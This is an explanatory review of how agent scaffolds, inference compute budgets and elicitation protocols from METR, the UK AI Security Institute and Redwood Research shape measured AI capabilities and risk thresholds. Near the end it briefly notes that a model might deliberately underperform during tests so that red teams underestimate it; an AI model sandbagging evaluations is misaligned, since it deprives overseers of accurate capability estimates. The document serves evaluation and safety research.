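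Starace's registered plan called for reasoning, but Starace turned it off for every model because the cost was hard to predict. A model that can reason at length before it acts may benefit less from a separate planning step, so the gaps could be smaller in normal use. Liu and Han found that the reasoning setting can change a comparison between scaffolds. When they turned off reasoning in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by 2 to 3 points in the other two scaffolds.

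The gap between the best and worst scaffolds can never be negative, so chance alone produces a positive gap even if the scaffolds are equally good. For GPT-5.5, no two scaffolds differed significantly at either level.

In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) found gaps of around 10 points between the best and worst scaffolds for newer models. They tested 12 models in five scaffolds on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant that every guest can reach and afford. Each model attempted each task three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort. The median gap was 9.9 points among the five strongest models and 6.2 points across the eleven models that ran in all five scaffolds.

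Most of the gap for OpenAI's leading models came from pairing them with Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.4% in Claude Code and between 62.4% and 65.3% in the other four scaffolds. A tester using Claude Code would have understated the model's best score by 10 points, while a tester using any of the others would have understated it by at most 3. For an assessor, the gap between the chosen scaffold and the best one matters more than the gap between the worst and the best. The largest gap in the study was 18 points, for Muse Wonder Full, which scored 38.1% in Claude Code and 56.0% in a scaffold called Pi.

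Several of the study's authors maintain OpenClaw, one of the five scaffolds, but its lead over the next scaffold was only a hundredth of a point. The grading may be a bigger concern, because GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the tested models, graded 90 of the 100 tasks. Human annotators agreed with about 90% of a sample of its decisions on individual criteria.

Some large gaps between scaffolds have mundane causes. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds that Liu and Han tested on their larger set. The model sometimes hit the length limit for a single response, and OpenCode did not prompt it to continue. Of the 34 attempts that ended this way, 33 failed. Yet with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest tasks.

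*When Agents Fail* (2026) reports a similar reversal on Terminal-Bench 2. MiniMax M3 scored 18 points higher in OpenCode than in DeepAgents, averaged over four attempts, while a DeepSeek model did best in DeepAgents. More than a third of the runs in DeepSeek's own scaffold ended abnormally, so such comparisons partly measure whether the software keeps running.

The code that connects a scaffold to a benchmark can matter even more. Liu and Han point out that one scaffold in *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), which tests scaffolds on programming tasks, scored 19.1% with a minimal version of this code and 73.4% with a complete one. An assessor who saw only the lower score might wrongly conclude that the model lacked an ability.

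The required form of an answer can have the same effect. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right venue, but 331 failed only because they did not name the files they had used. With GPT-6.1 Sol, eight of nine attempts in Codex failed for this reason alone, compared with one of nine in OpenClaw. When Koc and colleagues rescored the benchmark without its criteria on naming sources and ignoring outdated information, Codex moved from fourth place to first.

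Answer format also appears to explain much of the variation in safety scores. Gringras's *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared six frontier models in four configurations. According to Starace's summary, scaffolds had little effect on measured safety when the evaluation format stayed the same. The study measured how safely models behaved, so it doesn't show that scaffolds have little effect on dangerous capabilities.

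### Whether scaffolds matter more than models

Gundlach and colleagues go much further, concluding that scaffolds explain more of the variation in performance at a given price than models do in their data. They used results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of 18 models on a range of agent benchmarks. The leaderboard typically runs each model in both a general-purpose scaffold and one designed for the benchmark. In the most extreme cases, the benchmark-specific scaffold matched the accuracy of the general one at about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that the price of a fixed level of AI performance falls about tenfold a year, so they equate this saving with roughly two years of progress.

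To compare scaffolds with models, they predicted each score from its cost and benchmark, then added either the model or the scaffold to the calculation. Adding the scaffold improved the prediction more.

This result is hard to interpret because most of the specialist scaffolds on the leaderboard ran on only one benchmark. The adjustment for such a scaffold only has to fit the results on that benchmark, while the adjustment for a model has to fit its results on every benchmark it attempted, which gives scaffolds an advantage in explaining the data. Including cost may also reduce the apparent effect of models, since stronger models often cost more per token. Gundlach and colleagues warn that specialist scaffolds may work poorly outside their own benchmarks, and that the results depend on the general scaffold they chose for comparison.

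Koc and colleagues ran nearly every model in every scaffold on the same tasks and found almost the reverse. Models accounted for 95.7% of the variation in scores, scaffolds for 0.4%, and particular pairings and chance for the remaining 4%. These shares depend on which models a study includes. The models' average scores ranged from 19% to 62%, so differences between models were bound to dominate. Among the five strongest, the models' share fell to 65.6% and the scaffolds' rose to 16.5%.

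The two studies differ less over individual pairings of model and scaffold. Gundlach and colleagues found that moving from the general scaffold to a specialist one on GAIA made some models cheaper and more accurate, but made others less accurate, more expensive or both. On ScienceAgentBench, the specialist scaffold improved every model and made it cheaper to run. *Claw-SWE-Bench* also found that one scaffold, Hermes Agent, had the highest average with every model. It ran three models in seven scaffolds on 350 tasks, three times each. But Hermes came third of five on ShellBench's everyday tasks, so a scaffold that leads on one kind of work may not lead on another.

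The evidence on rankings conflicts too. Gundlach and colleagues found that changing the scaffold substantially reordered the models on most of the benchmarks they examined. Ndzomga's *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) covered 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. Starace reports that it found the order of agents stayed stable when scaffolds changed, although predictions of their scores became less accurate. Stable rankings are of limited use for capability thresholds, because a threshold depends on a model's score rather than its rank.

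### The dispute over the trend

The effect may be shrinking because developers now train models to do things that scaffolds once supplied, such as planning, using tools and recovering from errors. METR's 2024 experiment is consistent with this: OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 improved the model more than three times as much as METR's scaffolds did. Gundlach and colleagues consider a more extreme possibility, that future models will build whatever tools they need and no longer require elaborate scaffolds. They think scaffolds are more likely to stay as important as they are now or become more so, but say their data cannot show how scaffolds have improved over time.

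Two experiments came close to measuring scaffold overhang by testing a fixed model with different versions of its scaffold. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 in a version of Claude Code from a year earlier, and the number of hard tasks it solved differed by at most one from its result in the current version. They also cite Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), who tested 35 consecutive releases of one programming scaffold with a fixed model. The score did not improve significantly, but token use nearly doubled.

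These are the strongest results for the view that scaffolds now add little, but both concern programming. Liu and Han's test had only 45 tasks, too few to exclude a moderate gain. The companies that release these products also care about things other than benchmark scores, such as convenience for users, so a series of releases without a gain doesn't show that a gain was impossible.

Simple scaffolds are also enough for some strong models. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 37 of the 45 hard tasks in mini-SWE-agent, which has a single tool, and 36 or 37 in Claude Code. Removing either the file-editing tools or the command line from Claude Code left Claude Opus 5 within one task of its normal result. By contrast, Liu and Han cite an experiment in which better context management nearly doubled the score of a small model limited to a 20,000-token context window. A model with a larger context window may not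 need this help.

Starace tested a registered prediction that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. At Level 1, with the faulty attempts excluded, the Claude models fit the prediction well, as the gap fell from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. At Level 2 the gaps were 26, 22 and 28, so the strongest Claude model was the most sensitive. A formal test confirmed that scaffold effects differed between models, but the overall direction contradicted the prediction.

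This does not establish that the effect grows with capability. The software defect did the most damage to Claude's Level 2 results. If the faulty attempts count as failures, the gaps are 20, 10 and 14 points, with no clear trend. GPT-5.5 was among the most accurate models in the study and had the smallest Level 2 gap. Once the faulty attempts were excluded, Opus scored above 80% in every scaffold at Level 1, so it had little room to improve there. Starace suggests that this ceiling could explain the difference between the levels. Alternatively, a poor scaffold may waste more of a strong model's ability when the task is hard.

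The similar Level 2 gaps for Haiku and Opus also have different causes. Haiku scored 51% with the planner, actor and rater but only 25% with the scaffold that wrote a plan first and then executed it, while Opus scored 84% and 82% with the same two scaffolds. This supports the claim that some complex scaffolds are useful only with capable models, in which case better models could make more scaffolds useful.

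Koc and colleagues' median gap was also larger for the strongest models than for the full group. This seems to show the effect growing, but much of the difference may come from measuring the gap in percentage points. GPT-6 Luna, the weakest model, ranged from 15.1% to 21.3%, a gap of about 6 points. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest, ranged from 55.4% to 65.3%, a gap of about 10. But the scaffold mattered about equally to both models when measured by the odds of success (the ratio of passes to failures), which were about 1.5 times as high in the best scaffold as in the worst.

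Training a model to work well in one scaffold might remove the need for outside improvements there but make the model worse in other scaffolds. Liu and Han cite a study by Thangarajah and colleagues (2026) of models fine-tuned on records of work in one scaffold. Those models lost as much as 29 points when they moved to another scaffold, while models without this fine-tuning varied far less. The low scores of OpenAI's models in Claude Code are consistent with this. All three made at least 144% more tool calls there than their average across the scaffolds Koc and colleagues measured, although the study cannot identify the cause.

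The two sides of the dispute are partly measuring different things. A model can do badly in many existing scaffolds even if a new one would add almost nothing to its best score. Assessors therefore need to choose the scaffold carefully, but only improvement beyond the best existing scaffold adds to the allowance for future ones. The year-old version of Claude Code and the 35 releases are more direct evidence about that improvement than the 28-point gap on GAIA.

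### What could reconcile the results

A good part of the disagreement comes from how good the weaker scaffold was in each study. Liu and Han compared three scaffolds that people already use for serious programming work, and found small differences. Starace's baseline lacked a search tool that both alternatives had. Gundlach and colleagues compared specialist scaffolds with a general one that makes the model write Python code for every action, even searching the internet. They note that an even weaker baseline, with no tools at all, would have made many of the other scaffolds look far better.

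The type of task may also affect how much the scaffold matters, but it is not a complete explanation. Small differences also appear outside code repair. When Liu and Han ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 400 spreadsheet tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than 2 points between scaffolds. *A²E* (2026) ran one model in nine scaffolds and found similar success rates on DeepSearchQA, a search benchmark, even though token use varied nearly tenfold. Yet some of the largest gaps were on GAIA, which also requires searching. Within programming, Arjmandi's opposite results for contest problems and company code suggest that even closely related tasks can favour different scaffolds.

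A third possible factor is how closely the test resembles the model's training tasks. Developers train models heavily on programming, which might explain why a strong model needs only a bare command line for programming tasks. On the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra's scores with two different scaffolds differed by 37 points. That fits this explanation but can't confirm it, because the two runs may also have used different amounts of computation.

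A direct test would run several generations of one developer's models in the same old and new scaffolds, on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. It would repeat every run and give each scaffold the same tools and rules for answers. If the benefit of the new scaffolds shrank in later models only on familiar tasks, that would support the view that training replaces scaffolding where developers have trained for the work. Assessors would then have reason to be wary of results from programming benchmarks, because developers may do less to train models for dangerous abilities, as METR noted in 2024.

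## How much of the gain comes from spending more computation?

A model can score much higher when it runs for longer, even if its weights and scaffold stay the same. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested several models with larger compute budgets in a single scaffold. Average scores rose by about 12 percentage points on advanced mathematics but barely changed on medical questions. It is harder to say how much of the gain from newer scaffolds comes from extra computation, because many comparisons between scaffolds don't hold the compute budget fixed.

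### How a scaffold turns tokens into performance

The simplest way to use extra tokens is to let the agent keep working, so it can run more tests and correct more mistakes. Compaction lets it continue once the context window is full. The scaffold can also make repeated attempts, then use a test program, a vote or another model to choose a result.

Repeated attempts can greatly improve a low success rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is:

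1 − (1 − p)^N

An agent with a 5% chance of success per attempt has about a 36% chance of failing 20 times in a row (0.95^20), so it has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

Repeated attempts help less if they tend to fail for the same reason. Suppose the 5% success rate is an average over many tasks. If the agent has a 10% chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest, 20 attempts at each task solve about 44% of all the tasks. If it always solves 5% of the tasks and never solves the others, 20 attempts still solve only 5%.

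A person or program also has to recognise which result is correct. Picking one of the 20 results at random gives a correct one 5% of the time, the same as a single attempt. An imperfect checker does better, but each attempt gives it another chance to accept a wrong result. Suppose it accepts every correct result and 5% of the wrong ones, and the scaffold stops at the first result it accepts. The chance of ending with a correct result within 20 attempts is then about 45%, compared with the 64% that a perfect checker would give. Repetition therefore suits tasks with a reliable check, such as whether a program runs or an exploit gives access.

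The same computation could instead go into one long run. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) compared long runs with independent restarts on 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes or speeding up code, where a program scores every solution and the best one counts. Its baseline is the probability that one set of independent attempts beats another. If one side makes n attempts and the other makes m, every attempt is equally likely to be the best, so the first side wins with probability n/(n + m). Ten times as many attempts gives odds of 10 to 1.

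Four agents each ran for up to 100 million tokens. Several at first improved faster than restarts would have, but after the scaffold had compressed the context a few times, they improved no faster than restarts, or more slowly. On one packing problem, the ratings imply that three parallel runs would beat one long run using the same total computation about 82% of the time, and that ten short runs would beat it about 89% of the time.

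McFadyen and colleagues found that the best way to split a budget among runs depends on the task. Dividing the budget among ten runs raised the share of solved questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, from 42% to 61%. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, the share rose only from 67% to 70%. Newer models gained less from the split, and some did worse on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. In these figures, a task counts as solved if any of the ten runs was right, so the gains depend on somebody being able to pick out the right answer.

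### What AISI's paper found

The main experiment covered six models from Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model attempted each task in ten runs, five with feedback on whether its answers were correct and five without. A run could include up to 999 submissions, and the scaffold summarised earlier work when the context passed 130,000 tokens.

The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above the upper end of the range typical in published tests. Gains are in percentage points, except for HealthBench, which is scored on its own points scale.

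| Benchmark | Typical budget, in tokens | AISI's budget, in tokens | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (Hard) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains are imprecise. FrontierMath had only 12 tasks, so a gain of 11.7 points equals between one and two tasks, and the stated error is almost as large as the gain. The scoring was also generous: a run counted as a success if any submission was correct, even if the model then changed its answer. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the solve rate on most benchmarks.

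The gains on software look much smaller than those in AISI's summary for general readers. *More compute, more capability* reports that performance rose by about 25% on the two software benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens, and by about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam up to 5 million. News coverage such as The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* repeats the figures. Neither article specifies whether the rises are relative or in percentage points.

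The 22% figure is almost certainly relative. The paper gives a gain of 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam over a wider range of budgets, and its curves can only rise, so the gain over part of that range can't be 22 points on the same data. The paper has no software figure for 1 million to 10 million tokens, but the 25% is probably relative too. At the full budget, a single run solved about two-thirds of the tasks on each software benchmark, so a relative rise of 25% to that level would be about 13 points. Most of that rise would come at budgets below those where the paper starts measuring gains, which would explain why it finds such small ones.

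The widely repeated figure of 8% for cybersecurity comes from an earlier study, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI and the security company Irregular published in March 2026. It found that raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens increased the share of AISI's tasks that agents solved by about 8 percentage points. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points, so each further gain of that size took twice as many tokens as the last.

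All ten models that AISI tested on short cybersecurity tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, by at least 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in budget, whereas every model levelled off within 16,000 tokens on HealthBench. But a score can also level off because of the test's rules. AISI's scaffold ended a run if the model kept submitting essentially the same answer. Without feedback, 92% of runs on SWE-Bench Pro ended this way and only 8% used up the budget, so most of the extra tokens went unused.

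Agents can also spend tokens refining a poor plan. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) tracked the tokens used by agents whose job was to improve other AI models. On the hardest benchmark, about 14 million extra tokens led to one more correct answer, which was within the normal variation between tests.

Newer models gain more from large budgets, but only on some benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues looked at how fast scores rose with the budget once a model had begun to solve tasks. Scores rose faster for newer models on the cybersecurity tasks, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, but there was little or no pattern on the other three benchmarks. Where the pattern holds, a test that keeps the same budget from year to year will understate each new model's capability by more than the last model's.

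### Why a failure at a fixed budget is incomplete evidence

AISI also measures cyber ability by an 80% time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI estimates that the best models have a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

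Unless AISI has added longer tasks since May 2026, the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation beyond anything it tested. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task in the suite at that time took 12 hours, and only six took eight hours or more. AISI explained then that it kept the 2.5-million-token cap, which it knew understated the models' abilities, because success rates without the cap were too high to calculate a horizon.

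Statisticians call a run that hits its token limit a censored observation. If the agent solves the task within the limit, the testers learn how many tokens it needed. If the limit stops it, they learn only that the limit was not enough. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) makes this point about time limits. An agent that was stopped might have needed one more step, or it might never have succeeded. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends.

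Some failures are not censored in this way, and longer limits would not help with them. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treats a run that reaches a fixed step limit as censored, but excludes runs that end because the software could not read the agent's output.

Counting censored runs as failures distorts the results most on long tasks. AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve a task with the time a person would take. Across 289 software and cybersecurity tasks, the tokens needed rose by a factor of roughly 1.6 to 2 each time the human time doubled. A fixed budget therefore runs out on the longest tasks first. The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a test limited to 10 million would have recorded no completions.

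For this reason, McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report a curve instead of one score. The curve shows the share of runs that have produced a correct answer within each budget b, which is C(m, s, b) in the earlier notation, with the model and scaffold fixed. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. If it has flattened, more tokens would probably add little in that scaffold, although a different scaffold might still raise the score. One set of long runs gives the whole curve if testers record when each success came.

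### Telling better design from more spending

A scaffold that calls the model five times may beat one that calls it once simply because of the extra calls. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, divides the gain of a multi-agent system, in which several copies of a model exchange messages, into two parts:

total gain = (new system − best simpler method on the same budget) + (best simpler method on the same budget − single attempt)

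Part of a scaffold's gain comes from its design, and the rest comes from computation. In one study that the paper reanalyses, copies of a model that debated their answers scored 71.5%, compared with 67.0% for a single attempt. A majority vote among five independent answers, before any debate, scored 74.7%. The debate seemed to add 4.5 points over a single attempt, but it scored about 3 points lower than the vote despite using more computation.

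Across nine studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat a single attempt and the study also reported a baseline with several attempts. In 53 of them, the multi-agent system had no advantage over that baseline. The proportion may differ for scaffolds that add tools or memory. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by giving teams and single agents the same total number of model calls.

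Two systems given the same token budget may still use different amounts of computation. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave a single agent and a chain of agents the same requested number of thinking tokens. With 100 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 46% as a chain and 33% as a single agent, but the chain also wrote almost four times as many visible words. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent led by 55% to 51%, so a tester who used only the smaller budget would have picked the wrong system for the larger one.

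A tester can credit the design without matching computation exactly, provided it beats a simpler method that had at least as much. If a simpler method does as well with no more computation, the design has added nothing. The ARC-AGI-3 gains don't pass the first test, because the computation budgets may have differed.

Good design can probably also save tokens. Vats and Golev found 40-fold differences, and Gundlach and colleagues found hundredfold cost savings. An actor can use those savings to make more attempts.

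### Budgets, thresholds and falling prices

AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If the capability threshold were 20%, the same model in the same scaffold would pass as safe at the smaller budget but could trigger safeguards at the larger one. A threshold result therefore means little unless evaluators report the budget. If the success rate is still rising at the largest budget tested, they have reason to allow for a higher rate with more tokens.

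The larger budget is not expensive. In the March study, AISI's runs at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. Irregular suggests measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At $10 a run and a 5% success rate, each success costs $200 on average. Testing costs far more because evaluators must run many tasks many times, while an attacker may need only one success.

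Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* argues that open-weight models would matter somewhat less if capability came to depend on heavy spending while a model runs. Anyone who downloads the weights would still have to pay for the computation. That protection weakens as the price of tokens falls. An individual may later be able to afford a budget that only a well-funded group can afford at release, and could then get the higher score from the same weights and scaffold. Extra computation can also help small models catch up. Goemans and colleagues cite a method of combining many answers that brought a 4-billion-parameter model level with larger reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini.

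## How do developers and testers find the strongest available scaffold?

Testers look for a strong scaffold mainly by trial and error. They start with a working agent, study its failures, improve the scaffold on one set of tasks and then score it on another. Nobody can try every scaffold, so testers increasingly ask what an actor with a given amount of skill, money and time could get from the model. Anthropic and OpenAI define some of their thresholds in terms of such actors. But the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 doesn't specify how hard the company must search for stronger scaffolds.

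### The search, step by step

In its March 2024 guidelines, METR calls for the best available scaffold, which must at least let the model reason step by step, run commands and see their output, and handle tasks too long for its context window. METR expected AI companies to have much better agents than this minimum, for example with stronger browsing tools. Under the guidelines, a company with several versions of a scaffold should use the highest-scoring one or explain why the versions it chose to run are likely to do best.

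The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist that the institute's researchers follow. They choose a baseline and a type of analysis, then run a small pilot study. A weak baseline can exaggerate a gain, as probably happened in Starace's comparison on GAIA. The researchers also report failed experiments so that colleagues don't repeat them.

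Testers then divide up the tasks, because they need to score the scaffold on tasks they didn't use to improve it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, calls neglect of this rule one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, suggests three separate sets as a starting point:

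- two to five tasks for early experiments
- 70–80% of the tasks for tuning the prompts and settings
- 20–30% for the final score.

Its guide mainly concerns simpler tests than those for agents, but the network notes that many of the same practices apply to both.

Testers need a separate set of tasks to measure the scaffold they choose, or they can mistake luck for a good design. Suppose they try 20 scaffolds on the same 25 tasks, and every scaffold has a 50% chance of solving each task. The top scorer would typically solve about 69% of those tasks, but only about 50% of new ones.

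Holding tasks back makes the final score less precise, because it then rests on fewer tasks. If testers keep 25 of 100 tasks for the final score and the agent attempts each once, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 20 points. That is too imprecise to confirm a gain like the 8 points METR measured from its own scaffolding in 2024. In METR's example protocol, testers who want 95% confidence repeat the tasks until the whole confidence interval is below the threshold, with a correction for stopping early. If they can't get the whole interval below the threshold, they treat the model as above it. Repeating tasks reduces the effect of luck in individual attempts, but it doesn't make up for a narrow choice of tasks.

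Next, the testers read the records of failed runs. METR sorts failures into three types:

- **Spurious failures** have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. The scaffold may cut off part of the instructions, or the model may submit an answer without checking it despite having plenty of tokens left.
- **Real failures** have no obvious fix. The model may misunderstand a difficult technical concept, for instance.
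- **Tradeoffs** have an easy fix for one kind of task that could cause problems on another. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but if it checked less, it might make more mistakes elsewhere.

On the tuning tasks, the testers fix or work around every spurious failure and try to reduce the others. They can stop once they have addressed all the major types of failure, or the five most important if new types keep appearing. They then run the held-back tasks, where they still correct spurious failures but normally leave real ones alone. They can treat tradeoffs as spurious, or work on them during tuning and accept any that remain.

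These decisions can determine whether a model passes. In an invented test of 50 tasks, an agent succeeds on 20, for a raw score of 40%, and the testers classify its failures as 9 spurious, 6 tradeoffs and 15 real. METR allows testers to count spurious failures as successes, which would raise the score to 58%. If they instead fixed the problems and reran those 9 tasks, and the agent succeeded on 6, the score would be 52%. If they counted both the spurious failures and the tradeoffs as successes, it would be 70%. With a threshold of 60%, the result could depend on how they handled the 6 tradeoffs.

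METR limits this discretion by requiring a written explanation for every final run that fell short of the best score, which an outside reviewer can check against the transcript. If the overall score drops significantly after testers exclude or repeat runs, METR treats that as evidence of gaming. A low success rate on easy tasks may mean the elicitation was poor. If the model scores much higher on the tuning tasks than on the held-back ones, the testers may have fitted the scaffold too closely to the tuning tasks. Such a scaffold can make a model look weaker on new tasks, so METR suggests also trying a less specialised version. It also recommends running the procedure on a well-understood model first, to see whether the score is reasonable.

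METR's definition of a real failure includes failures that better software could prevent, if that software would take a lot of work to identify or build. The procedure therefore leaves out part of the scaffold overhang by design. One of METR's examples in 2024 was the difficulty of compressing the history of a long task to fit the context window. Codex now does this routinely through compaction. A tester who followed the guidelines correctly in 2024 could have recorded as real some failures that a later scaffold would have prevented.

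At the end, the testers write a report and declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that any safety margin they used is sufficient. METR would ideally check these declarations later, by having another team try to beat the score or by comparing the projected performance with what agents actually achieve. Anthropic could not comfortably have made the first declaration about its 49% on SWE-bench Verified, because it expected developers to beat that score quickly. That result was not part of a threshold assessment, but it shows how hard it is to make this declaration when many people are working on the same tasks.

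METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" because it had not yet used them in a full evaluation. It also had not tested whether the three types of failure respond to further work as it expected.

### Why "strongest available" needs a limit

Even a small number of design choices produces too many scaffolds to test. Ten yes-or-no choices give 1,024 combinations. If a run costs $10, testing every combination five times on each of 50 tasks would cost about $2.6 million. Real scaffolds involve far more than ten choices, and many of these, such as the wording of a prompt, have countless options.

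METR designed its protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month. Under its basic test, the team has done enough if another team could not "rapidly and predictably" improve the model's performance on the held-back tasks. Improvements that would take a long research project or a lucky discovery don't count. The test still depends on a judgement about other people's abilities, but METR requires a written report, which at least lets outsiders challenge that judgement.

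METR sets a token budget for each attempt, which should be worth at least twice what it would cost to pay a person to do the task. If an engineer who costs $75 an hour would need eight hours, the budget would be at least $1,200. At the average cost in AISI's March 2026 study, that would pay for about 120 runs with a limit of 50 million tokens each. Unlike a fixed token cap, a budget set in money also allows more tokens as prices fall.

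How hard testers should search also depends on what they want to know. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, testers need to draw out a model's abilities only as far as is relevant to what they are measuring, which doesn't always mean seeking the highest possible score. For a test of ordinary use, the relevant level may be the model's performance with a typical customer's scaffold. For a capability threshold, it depends on who might cause the harm.

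The AI Security Institute uses elicitation experiments to model different types of malicious actor. These actors differ in how well they can apply elicitation techniques, whether they know enough about a subject to write good prompts and judge the answers, and how much computation they can use. An experiment with a plain prompt and a small budget might represent one actor, and one with several cooperating agents might represent another.

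In the earlier notation, testers who base an assessment on actor A try to estimate best(K_A, b_A), where K_A is the set of scaffolds the actor could build or obtain in a given period and b_A is the inference budget available to the actor. They can't measure an absolute ceiling, meaning the highest score any possible scaffold could reach with any budget, because it includes scaffolds nobody has thought of. An absolute ceiling would also be the wrong standard for some thresholds. For example, a threshold that concerns amateurs working alone doesn't need to cover what a government laboratory could do with the model.

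Published capability thresholds depend partly on who is using the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold for models that significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Another concerns novel weapons and a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) refers to novices in its "High" biological and chemical threshold and to experts in part of its "Critical" one. The same model may therefore need two scaffold searches, with different budgets and amounts of expert help.

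Skill is difficult to simulate because using a scaffold takes much less skill than building one. A novice who can install software has access to any scaffold that an expert has published. Strands Agents, for example, has released the code behind its near-perfect score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. K_A should therefore include every public scaffold that the actor could run, even those the actor could not have designed. A tester who represents a novice with a crude scaffold may underestimate what novices can do.

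The strongest available scaffold also depends on the period considered, since people continue to publish scaffolds after an assessment. In METR's protocol, testers adjust the measured score to estimate what the model could do after a given number of months of further elicitation, then compare the adjusted score with the threshold. METR leaves the number of months open, and the adjustment depends on which action the developer is considering. If the developer is considering publishing the weights, for instance, the adjustment has to allow for fine-tuning by outsiders.

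### Whether a thorough search sets an upper limit

If an agent completes a task, the model can do it in at least one scaffold. Testers whose agents all fail need a further argument to conclude that nobody else would succeed. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out the assumptions such an argument needs.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, defines a capability evaluation as one that gives an upper limit on how dangerous a model's performance could be in a particular setting. The developer finds this limit by having a red team, a group of testers, play the part of the attackers it is worried about. If the red team is at least as capable as the real attackers and still can't get a dangerous result, the attackers should fail too.

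Redwood gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors. They would probably outnumber all the lone terrorists who might misuse the model, and each would probably be more skilled. The comparison is plausible because it specifies who the attackers are. Redwood doubts that a developer could assemble a red team to match the whole machine-learning research community.

The argument also requires the model and its surroundings to stay the same. If scaffolds improve radically, an open-weight model could become much more dangerous than it was during the tests. Redwood points out that a red team can read the same published research as a lone attacker, so new public methods don't necessarily give the attacker an advantage. But a red team that finished in January has not tried a scaffold published in June, so the upper limit holds only if the team keeps testing or starts again when better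 methods appear.

Redwood therefore recommends repeating evaluations as scaffolding and training methods advance, and treating conditions as fixed between evaluations. This gives the developer a series of temporary upper limits. It works best for a model that remains secure on the developer's servers, because the developer can still add restrictions if a later test gives a worse result.

The tasks are another possible weakness, because testers usually can't have a model carry out a real attack. Instead, they use a substitute that resembles part of one and estimate the danger from the result. A red team may get the best possible score on the substitute and still misjudge the danger. A model might also deliberately perform badly during tests, which could lead even a skilled red team to underestimate its abilities.

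Barnett and Thiergart (2024) are more pessimistic. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, they argue that evaluations can establish lower limits on a model's capabilities but not upper ones, and that current methods can't overcome this. They accept that evaluations can assess certain misuse risks with enough effort, which is compatible with Redwood's argument about particular attackers. Testers might reasonably conclude that lone amateurs could not use a model for a certain attack this year, without being able to show that the model would fail in every possible scaffold.

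METR ran into this problem when it tested OpenAI's o1. A little work on the scaffold substantially improved performance, and many of the remaining failures still looked fixable. METR could not confidently set an upper limit on the model's capabilities in the time it had access. This suggests that the search for a stronger scaffold stopped too early, as would a performance curve that was still rising at the largest token budget.

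METR's method doesn't produce a strict lower limit either. As METR's *Resources* acknowledges, the result can be too high if testers misclassify real failures as spurious. It can be too low if an easily fixed weakness never shows up as a specific failure. In the invented test above, the 20 completed tasks are direct evidence of what the agent could do. The higher scores of 58% and 70% also include tasks it never completed, so they are estimates of what it could do after further work.

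METR did propose one provisional upper limit on risk. Its protocol converts success rates on tasks of different lengths into a time horizon. The tasks fall into levels, each covering tasks up to four times as long as the level before. If L is the sum of the average success rates across the levels, the horizon in hours is:

H = 4^L / 60

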